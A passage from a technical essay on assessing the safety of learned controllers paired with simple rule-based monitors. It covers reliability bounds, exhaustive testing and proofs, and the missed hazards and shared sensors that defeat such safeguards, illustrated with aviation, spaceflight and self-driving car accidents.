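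Their example of a tripwire causing harm is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset the electronics after receiving roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered physically implausible and treated as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving the code correct would not have prevented the reset.

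Trying to suppress spurious trips can also make a monitor depend on the system it is supposed to check. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. The computer in charge of pumping the fuel had been unable to send its commands over the data bus. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could issue a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

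### Later refinements

Few assessors can describe exactly how their doubts about two components are linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, found bounds that need only the assessor's beliefs about each component separately. One of their rules is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the network's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that the rule's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

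That still leaves up to 15% doubt, and what happens in those cases matters a great deal. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that one component's pfd is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that the other component's probability of imperfection, in a slightly relaxed sense, is below 1 in 100. The resulting bound on the system's average pfd is about 0.05, which is useless, because the assessor's beliefs allow a 5% chance that both components are hopeless.

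If the assessor is also certain that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and the probability of imperfection no worse than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. Most of the improvement comes from ruling out very high values of these probabilities, so an assessor may gain more by establishing a modest limit with near certainty than by trying to support a stricter one.

The relaxed sense of perfection deals with a problem in testing, which is that a long run without failures might mean either that a rule is perfect or that its faults are very rare. Zhao and colleagues show that more testing can fail to settle which is true. In one example, an assessor believes that 90% of the programs a team might write are perfect and 7% fail more than once in 1,000 demands. The other 3% could fail at any lower rate. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the bound on the probability of imperfection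 is 2.8%. After 10 million it is still 2.8%, because testing has already ruled out the programs that fail often and may never expose the remaining faults.

They therefore call a component quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some tiny value ε. With ε at 1 in a million, the same 10 million demands reduce the probability that the program falls short to about 1 in a million. The bound on the system's pfd becomes

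$$\varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

where *p*_B is now the probability that the rule is not quasi-perfect. For the earlier figures of 0.001 and 0.01, this raises the bound only from 10 to about 11 in a million, a small price for being able to learn from tests.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a flaw in the original worst-case assumption, which was that an imperfect rule fails whenever the network does. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that a braking rule is perfect, and in 5,000 tests the network fails once and the rule catches the error. Under that assumption, an imperfect rule would have failed too. The assessor must therefore conclude with certainty that the rule is perfect, which is absurd after a single successful emergency stop.

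If the rule fails once in testing, its probability of perfection falls to zero and it gets no credit from the assumption of possible perfection, even if it works on the other 4,999 demands. Popov also points out that an assessor who records only whether the whole system survived would miss a failure of either the rule or the network when the other coped, and would count the rule's failure as a success.

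None of this refutes the inequality. Assuming that an imperfect rule always fails safely bounds the risk before testing, but it describes the behavior of faulty rules poorly. An assessor should not use that assumption to interpret test results, and has to estimate the probability of imperfection in some other way.

### Where the number could come from

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' work doubted that assessors facing legal consequences would be any more willing to state these simpler beliefs than the complicated ones. Zhao and colleagues replied that the task is still difficult but much easier than before, and that an assessor who cannot state even these beliefs should decline to make a claim. Their answer is honest, though it may leave many projects without a number.

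A track record would be the most natural evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a rule has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, a team would need about 300 comparable rules, all known to be perfect. Hardly any team has written that many, and nobody can observe perfection directly.

Ordinary programming gives little reason to expect perfection. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, only 6 of the 27 anti-missile programs never failed. If those six were perfect, the probability of imperfection was about 78%, and multiplying a network's failure rate by 0.78 barely reduces it. A braking rule is far simpler, but it can still contain a mistake. Suppose the car ahead is 36 metres away and pulling away at 5 metres per second. The closing speed is −5 metres per second, so the calculated time to collision is −7.2 seconds. A carelessly written rule would apply full braking here because that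 value is below its 1-second threshold. If the controlled car has stopped, the same rule divides by zero to find the headway.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for software that engineers have verified very thoroughly, though they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. They draw some support from aviation, where software developed to the most demanding standards has a very good record. In their view, if the final assessment reveals even one fault, the developers must abandon the claim of perfection and replace the component entirely.

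### Testing every input

The most direct evidence that a rule is perfect comes from testing every case, and the NRC accepts such evidence for digital reactor equipment. An applicant can rule out a hidden design fault as a source of common-cause failure if testing covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs. For inputs such as temperature, testers must cover the whole operating range and the defined conditions above and below it. They must also exercise every path through the logic and every change between modes, and check each output against an answer fixed in advance. The tested equipment must accurately represent what the plant will install.

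The NRC expects only a few relatively simple designs to meet this standard. The table shows how quickly the number of tests grows, assuming a million tests per second. A 12-bit reading distinguishes 4,096 values.

| Inputs to the rule | Cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on/off switches | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 32 on/off switches | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 on/off switches | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
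| Three 12-bit readings | 69 billion | 19 hours |
| Four 12-bit readings | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| Three 12-bit readings at three successive moments | 3.2 × 10³² | 10¹⁹ years |

The braking rule uses distance, the car's own speed and the closing speed. If each is a 12-bit reading and the rule has no memory, a computer can test every case in less than a day. With a fourth 12-bit reading, perhaps for the slope of the road, the same computer would need nine years, although a large cluster could still test every case.

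A rule that stores past readings is much harder to test exhaustively. To avoid braking on a single bad reading, a designer might make the rule wait for three dangerous readings in a row. Testing every possible sequence of three readings is then hopeless. If testers can set the rule's internal counter directly, and know that the rule stores nothing else, they can test each counter value with each set of readings. With three counter values, this takes about 57 hours. But they need evidence beyond these tests that nothing else in the program affects the result, and the NRC's criterion calls for testing the sequences themselves.

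Exhaustive testing also requires 69 billion correct answers to check against. In practice a second program would supply them, and its author might also forget that a closing speed can be negative. The NRC excuses unused inputs from this testing if the system can force them to a defined safe state, so a designer who wants to test exhaustively has good reason to remove every input and every bit of memory the rule doesn't need.

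### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof covers all the cases. An engineer states the property in a precise language, and a program checks that it follows from the rule's code. The property might be that, for every permitted distance and speed, the rule brakes at least as hard as the table of limits requires and never brakes when both times are above their thresholds. The proof would fail on the negative closing speed and the division by zero until the engineer fixed both. Other tools instead generate a monitor's code from the stated property.

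Memory is less of an obstacle to proof than to exhaustive testing. For the rule that waits for three dangerous readings, the engineer can prove that if the counter is right before a reading, it will be right after it, which covers sequences of any length. Littlewood and Rushby value proofs because a proof is equally credible for every demand, easy or difficult. But they note that a valid proof does not guarantee perfection, because the specification it relies on may be wrong.

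Even with the right specification, a proof covers only what the engineer modelled. A proof about source code does not cover the machine instructions the compiler produces, unless someone has also verified the compiler or those instructions. A proof that uses exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds. Four of Knight and Leveson's programmers made errors with cosines because they overlooked rounding. The proof may also assume that readings arrive ten times a second, or that the processor executes each instruction correctly. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of these things, but each extension makes it longer and adds new assumptions.

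The proof tools are another source of doubt. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists an unsound tool among the things an assessor must consider, along with a formal specification that is inconsistent, partly wrong or incomplete. Inconsistency is a particular problem because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a proof may succeed without establishing anything about the rule. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, discusses such hazards and proposes relative weights for them, which at least lets others criticise an assessor's judgement.

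These doubts belong in two different terms of the bound. An unsound tool or a faulty compiler raises the rule's probability of imperfection, but the network's pfd reduces the effect on the total. A misunderstood safety requirement may also have misled the people who trained the network, so it belongs in *C*, which counts in full toward the total.

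## Hazards that the rule does not describe

Even a proven braking rule can fail the second premise of the independence argument, that the rule covers the hazards that matter. Its designers may have failed to list a hazard or set a limit in the wrong place, or the rule may measure something that usually accompanies the harm rather than the harm itself.

### Missing hazards, wrong limits and stand-ins

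In 2007, American F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications when their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. A requirement covering the date line would take only one sentence to write, but someone has to think of the hazard first. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop asks whether the requirements should have mentioned the date line or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

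Engineers can also set the wrong limit on the right quantity. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* explains the Ariane 5 overflow this way. The software came from the Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity could never grow too large for 16 bits. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. Its developers had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements, and the accident report doesn't explain why.

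The braking rule has a similar weakness. At 30 metres per second, it begins to brake for a stationary vehicle 75 metres away. The car from the earlier example needs 50 metres to stop, but on ice, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 225 metres. Even full braking from 75 metres away would be far too late, although the rule would be working exactly as its table specifies.

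O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that monitored its firefighting water supply by measuring pressure. Low pressure set off an alarm, and staff would then arrange another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm could detect only low pressure, which usually, but not always, follows a loss of supply.

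The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software relied on a similar stand-in for touchdown. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A sensor in each leg signalled contact with the ground, but the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not include it. Investigators think the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

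### One list of hazards for both components

A gap in the rule causes an accident only if the network also gets that situation wrong. If the two components had unrelated gaps, the network would often handle what the rule missed. But the network's training scenarios and the rule's limits may come from the same hazard analysis, so both components could miss the same hazard.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to those losses. They turn each hazard into a constraint and design controls to enforce it. Hong and colleagues tried the early steps, with a language model's help, on an app that recommends hiking trails. They found 1,159 hazards, including some they say they would not have anticipated, merged them into 50, and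 designed controls for three of those. This is a good argument for listing hazards systematically, but even a list this long can omit some.

Suppose the list for the motorway car omits strong crosswinds on bridges, which occur on one trip in 100,000. The network has never trained in such winds, and the car leaves its lane half the time. The braking rule does not respond to lane departures. Crosswinds then cause 5 crashes per million trips, while the earlier multiplication predicted 1 collision per million from all the listed hazards combined. The rule's measured probability of failure on demand (pfd) does not apply to crosswinds, because the rule always fails against them. Tests drawn from the same list would not reveal the problem.

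Something like this happened to the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and English units. The developers had replaced a thruster equation without noticing that the old one contained a conversion factor of 4.45. Leveson cites their account that the hand-calculated answers for the acceptance test contained the same error, so the software's output matched them.

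Two teams that list hazards separately should miss fewer between them. If each team misses one hazard in ten, and their omissions are unrelated, only one in a hundred is missing from both lists. The real overlap is probably larger, because both teams are likely to miss the more obscure hazards, just as many of the programmers in the N-version experiments mishandled the same difficult inputs. Prokop still recommends that a dissimilar backup start from different requirements and stay separate through verification. Flaws in a shared specification can carry over to every system built from it, as the ambiguity about angles did in the 2026 replication.

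Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Say one team finds 40 hazards and the other 45, with 36 in common. The second team found 90% of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 45 suggest a total of about 50, one more than the 49 on the combined list. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, so a low estimate of missed hazards is only weak evidence that the list is complete, while a high one is a stronger sign that it is not.

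### How often failures start with the requirements

The figure engineers quote most often comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 15 of the booklet's 34 incidents (44%). Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

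The sample is small, and HSE used it to show that the failures were preventable, so it may not represent control systems in general. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995, long before anyone used a neural network to control a plant.

Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of that work, counts 209 with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Leveson reports that the safety-related errors most commonly came from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Testers caught all of these errors before they could do harm, so the mix of errors that cause accidents may be different.

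Prokop studied 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace, and judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of them, a category that includes missing requirements. Prokop also judged that 16% involved something the developers could not reasonably have known, and that 18% were ordinary programming mistakes. Prokop made these judgements in hindsight, when missing code is much easier to identify.

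Prokop also found that the software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or lagged badly in the rest. A timer can detect when a computer stops producing output, but detecting wrong output requires some idea of what the right output would have been, or at least of which outputs are dangerous.

Leveson goes much further in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. She writes that in 40 years of reading accident reports, hundreds of which involved software, she has seen none caused by a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's experience rather than a count that others can check. It also depends on how one classifies mistakes, because an inquiry can nearly always find a missing requirement that would have ruled out the bad code. Leveson herself allowed a possible exception in an earlier paper, a satellite lost after an engineer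 mistyped a number in a file of flight constants.

In these collections, perhaps about two-fifths of the failures began before anyone wrote the code, so proving the code correct would not have prevented them.

### Leveson's case against redundancy

Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, argues that neither more reliable components nor extra components that meet the same requirements can prevent an accident in which the software did exactly what its requirements called for. Extra components can also add faults. She cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in which every software problem during flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

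This objection is decisive against a second program written from the same wrong specification, but less so against a tripwire, which has its own requirement, usually about something that must not happen. Leveson complains that specifications rarely state what must not happen and that standards often forbid such statements. The part of the Mars Polar Lander's requirements that she saw appeared to have none. A tripwire that used a separate altitude measurement to prevent engine shutdown above a certain height might have saved the lander.

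But somebody has to realize that the software might shut the engines down too early before anyone can write a rule against it. Even the hazard analysis made after the loss listed the same single software hazard for every phase of the landing, that the flight software "fails to execute properly". Nobody could turn that into a rule. Leveson suggests naming the specific act, such as the software shutting down the descent engines too early, which an engineer could turn into a rule quite easily.

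### Whether limits are easier to state than the task

Engineers mostly use learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify. If they could write down exactly how to drive well, they could program it and would not need to train a network. A short written rule therefore seems unlikely to cover every way of driving badly.

The usual reply is that safe limits are often much easier to state than good performance. A building manager may not know the cheapest way to cool a building but still know when it is too hot. Such limits work best when the harm closely tracks something a sensor can measure.

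#### Temperature and pressure in a plant

Cooling a data centre suits the envelope approach well. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described a learned controller that was running the cooling in several data centres. It chose new equipment settings every five minutes. The system checked them against safety limits set by the centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits before applying them. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

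Operators can write limits for such plants because the quantity they measure is closely related to the harm. Server manufacturers publish the temperatures their machines can tolerate, and engineers can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst. Many plants had these limits long before anyone proposed a learned controller.

The old limits may still not cover things that only a new controller would do. Suppose a learned controller saves energy by switching pumps on and off every few minutes. Every temperature stays within its limits while the pumps wear out. The previous controller never did this, so nobody wrote a limit on switching. An engineer who notices can easily add one, but the first pump may already be damaged by then.

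#### A safe distance on the road

Driving is harder because the danger depends on what other people do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to define a safe distance formally. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because a car with no hardware faults or software bugs can still make decisions that cause a crash.

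The required gap depends on speeds, response times and braking limits, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*ᵣ, while the front car brakes at *b*_f from the start. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

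Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second and *a* is 2 metres per second squared. The answer then depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| 6 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 45 m |
| 4 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 85 m |

The mathematics is correct in every row. A car that follows at 19 metres is safe if the first row's assumptions are true, but may crash if its tyres are worn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the choice of values to discussions with regulators. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that no single set of values suits all conditions. In studies of real traffic, values that matched average human driving could be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Engineers can choose pessimistic values, and *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the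 formulas as intentionally conservative. But on a busy motorway, other drivers will keep moving into an 85-metre gap.

RSS also deliberately leaves out some accidents. It aims only to keep the car from causing accidents, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. For example, a car boxed in on all sides may have no safe action. If every driver followed RSS there would be no accidents, but human drivers do not, so the rule must allow for their "reasonable" mistakes, and somebody has to decide which mistakes count as reasonable. That seems a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not measure a passenger's chance of getting hurt.

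Even so, RSS supports the envelope reply fairly well. One line of algebra covers a large class of collisions, and people can openly debate its parameter values, while nobody has written a comparable formula for good driving as a whole.

#### Harm that depends on meaning

Hard-coded rules are weakest where the harm depends on what the output means. One hazard Hong and colleagues found was that their app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. A simple rule could block trails on an official list of closures. It would not block an open trail that is too hard for the beginner who asked, or the statement "the stream is easy to cross," which is true in August but dangerous while the snow is melting.

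To catch these errors, the monitor would have to understand the request, the answer and the weather, which takes much of the same judgement as giving good advice. Designers can use a learned monitor, but then they can no longer defend the monitor on the grounds that it is simple. They can also ban a whole kind of output or action regardless of its meaning, as permission rules for software agents do. A ban on all advice about streams would be easy to write and check, but hikers would lose a lot of useful advice.

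### Compiling laboratory rules into guards

Engineers can start from the written safety rules that laboratories already have. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such rules into checks on a robot's actions. A language model first translates each sentence into a fixed form that records the type of rule, the substances involved, the condition to check, the actions it applies to, how serious a breach is and what to do about it. Ordinary software then compiles the form into a guard.

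A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, for example, becomes a guard that blocks the robot from pouring one into a container holding the other. Because no language model runs while the robot is working, the finished guard is a tripwire, even though a learned system helped to write it.

Yang and colleagues tested the guards on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe:

| How the rules became guards | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 safe scenarios |
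|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Language model trained for the task | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

The trained model missed 29 unsafe scenarios. For 13 of these, the system had a suitable kind of guard, and a correct translation would have caught the problem. The other 16 needed kinds of guard that the system didn't have, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions, so better translation would not help with them.

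The translations were least accurate on the exact condition to check. On rules from sources the model had not seen in training, the best version reproduced the condition exactly only 23% of the time. Some of the rest may have been right, because the scoring could treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. The model was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, and Yang and colleagues think this is why the guards were useful despite so many wrong conditions.

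Many of the source sentences are standard chemical warnings about breathing vapours, ventilation, protective equipment and fire. Here too, the main guards compiled from them check stand-ins for the hazard, such as the robot's motion, the temperature and the order of the steps. These checks may well reduce the danger, but none of them measures what is in the air. The guard against dangerous mixtures uses a table of incompatible substances, so it allows any pair missing from the table.

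Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated runs with the full system, compared with 39.5% with guards written by the same language model before training. Guards written with simple text patterns gave 34.2%. The full system was an improvement over both, but nearly a quarter of its runs still included an unsafe event.

Fixed physical limits were the most effective kind of guard in a separate test, in which a poorly trained robot had to pour a liquid. With no guards, the robot committed 2.8 violations per run and succeeded 10% of the time. Limits that engineers had written directly for its joints, speed and workspace cut violations to 0.9 per run and raised success to 30%. With every kind of guard switched on, it committed 0.6 violations per run and succeeded 40% of the time. The test had only 30 runs per arrangement, all in simulation, but the result fits the pattern from plants and roads,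 where limits on measurable quantities are the easiest to get right.

The way Yang and colleagues counted violations probably makes the guards look more effective than they were. In the main simulations, they took the count from the guards' own log. In the pouring test, they scored the runs afterwards with a checker built from compiled guards. Neither count could include hazards outside the system's 15 types of rule. In the pouring test, they also recorded collisions, which fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per run with all the guards on. That is more convincing evidence, because a collision is a harm whether or not anybody wrote a rule against it.

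## Shared sensors, computers and actuators

A rule that covers the right hazards still needs accurate sensor readings and a working connection to the brakes. The third premise of the independence argument assumes both. An engineer can test much of this premise by tracing the signal from the road to the brake pads and marking everything that both the rule and the network depend on.

### From the road to the brakes

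For the motorway car, the places are these:

| Stage | What the rule and the network might share | How one fault could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One laser | Dirt on its cover hides a stationary lorry |
| Perception software | One list of detected objects | The software leaves the lorry off the list |
| Clock | One source of timestamps | Old distances look current |
| Processor | One chip | The chip overheats and stops |
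| Power | One supply | A short circuit cuts it off |
| Data network | One link to the brakes | A flood of messages delays every command |
| Actuator | One brake module | A valve sticks |

Some sharing is unavoidable. The car has one set of tyres, and on ice neither the network nor the rule can stop it quickly. For such parts, engineers have to rely on quality and inspection.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Two sensors that work on different physical principles may still depend on the same calibration procedure or clock.

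Public datasets of difficult driving mostly cover weather and contain few of the other faults. A team that used them to measure how often its rule and its network fail together would learn little about failures caused by, for example, clock faults. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data, so a team could corrupt the inputs to both the rule and the network and count the joint failures. The count would show how often both fail once a fault occurs, but not how often the fault occurs on the road.

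Any part that the learned controller and the tripwire share limits how safe the combination can be. Suppose both use one perception system, which misses an obstacle once in 10,000 demands. In a million demands, both will miss about 100 obstacles, and improving the tripwire's code cannot reduce that number.

Suppose that in a million demands, the shared perception misses the obstacle 100 times, and the network makes a mistake another 1,000 times with the obstacle correctly detected. A perfect rule that relies on the same perception catches all 1,000 mistakes but none of the 100 misses. A crude rule that has its own laser and fails on 1 demand in 50 lets through only 22 of the 1,100 failures, provided its failures are unrelated to the network's. It loses that advantage if the laser fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the network, as it might in snow, because it then lets through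 110.

### A rule that reads the network's object list

Perception software turns pixels and laser returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The list contains the numbers the rule needs, but in a modern car a neural network usually produces it. A rule that uses the list would therefore depend on a learned model.

If the perception network mistakes a white lorry standing across the road for sky, the lorry never gets onto the list. The rule then finds no vehicle ahead, so it has no headway or time to collision to calculate and sets no minimum braking force. The rule has no fault, and a proof of its code would still be valid, but it fails whenever this kind of mistake makes braking necessary.

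Such a rule is still worth having because it will brake the car if the list of objects is right but the path-planning software makes a mistake. It does not catch perception errors, so a simulator that gives it a perfect list will make it look much better than it is.

Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors often assume that the perception system's output is correct. They explain that this is hard to avoid because a simple rule cannot usefully compare raw pixel values with a limit. A rule based on laser distances would detect the lorry, but it would also cause some needless braking for harmless objects.

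Jackson and colleagues propose signed sensor readings, which are a partial remedy. A signature stops the main controller from altering a distance on its way to the monitor, but a laser with a dirty cover can still send a wrong distance with a valid signature.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 in June 1996 involved a safeguard designed on the assumption that if one inertial reference unit shut down, the other would still work. The rocket's specification required each of the two units to stop its processor after any software error, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). This was a small fixed rule with a preset protective action.

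The rule made sense for the random hardware failures its designers had in mind, because the main computer could switch to the other unit if one broke. But the overflow described earlier occurred in both units, about 0.05 seconds apart. According to the Board, both units were still healthy when they were switched off.

The calculation that overflowed aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from the Ariane 4. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the processor's load, having reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

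The common-cause failure then cascaded. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

One tripwire, the self-destruct system, did work as designed. The rupture of the links between the boosters and the main stage triggered it. Because the system responded to a physical break, the false flight data could not affect it, although by then nothing could have saved the rocket.

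The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping, and that engineers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct. The second recommendation matters more for a tripwire, because a backup chosen with only random failures in mind may be an exact copy of the primary, with the same software faults.

### The Uber test car

In 2018 a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official American investigation, describes how the car came to be set up so that the two systems could not run at the same time.

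Volvo's system could detect pedestrians and brake without the driver. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies gave two reasons:

- The radars of the two systems operated on the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
- The brake module had no way to decide which command took priority if both systems sent one.

Both are real engineering problems, one in sensing and the other in actuation. Uber dealt with them by removing the second system. Uber's own software did not fully replace that system, because it would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber left that braking to the person in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards a mobile phone.

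Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. A tripwire that required the label "pedestrian" would never have fired, but one that used only the tracked positions would have had data to act on. How much a tripwire shares with the controller therefore depends on which of the controller's outputs it reads, even when both use the same sensors.

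Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out the radar interference that was one reason the system had been switched off. It therefore shows what a working second system could have done, but not whether Volvo's would have worked alongside Uber's radar.

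The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems had removed a layer of redundancy. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, so the conflict could evidently be resolved.

### Multiplying the failure rates of separate sensors

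Some developers try to avoid shared perception by building two separate perception systems. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes in *True Redundancy* one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Its production design combines the two subsystems. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it.

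*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) sets out Intel's reasoning. Most developers combine all their sensors into one picture of the road. The sensors overlap, but the software may depend on having all of them, so mud on a camera lens can spoil the whole picture. If there are two subsystems and each can drive the car by itself, one can carry on when the other fails.

The multiplication also reduces the testing needed. Weast wants a car that goes 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures, which nobody can demonstrate by driving. He proposes showing that each of the two subsystems goes 10,000 hours between failures, which a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate in a few months. Multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* makes the same argument, with tens of thousands of hours of data in place of millions.

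Even if the failures are independent, the figure of 100 million hours assumes that two failures coincide whenever they fall within the same hour. Counting by the minute gives 6 billion hours from the same test results. The right figure depends on how long failures last. Weast's figure is cautious if most last seconds, but too high if they often last for hours, as they can when mud covers a lens.

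#### The case for approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed the approach at Mobileye, ask for less than exact independence. They assume only that joint failures are at most *c* times as common as the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le c \times P(A) \times P(B)$$

With Weast's figures, the car meets the target of 10 million hours if *c* is at most 10. In the earlier snow example, *c* was 50.

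They support the assumption with physics. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which seldom affect a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but tend to cause different errors. The camera tends to miss real objects, while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, because particles in the air reflect its pulses. They argue that if engineers count misses and false detections separately, each kind of error may still be nearly independent between the two sensors.

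This is a good argument for using different sensors, but weaker support for a particular value of *c*. Fog and rain also weaken a lidar's signal, as Possenti and colleagues note, so the same fog can make both the camera and the lidar miss a real object.

#### How much correlation is too much

The most direct challenge to the arithmetic is Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. For two subsystems that each fail with probability *p*, they show that

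$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. The correlation limits the benefit of a second subsystem much as the beta factor does. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the pair can be at most about 100 times safer than one subsystem.

In the most favourable estimate, testing a perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Testing two independent subsystems would take about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise that to about 37 billion.

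Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the lidar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles that the camera misses, a team needs about 3,000 camera misses. If the camera misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles, the team has to drive past about three million obstacles, which is enough data to test the pair directly.

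The experiments used much simpler tasks than driving. When two networks learned to recognise handwritten letters, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 if they shared the same training data, design and starting method, and still 0.58 if all three were different. Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and changing the design made hardly any difference.

Viewing three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to justify multiplying the error probabilities. Gottschalk and colleagues say that these results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

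#### What cameras and lidar miss together

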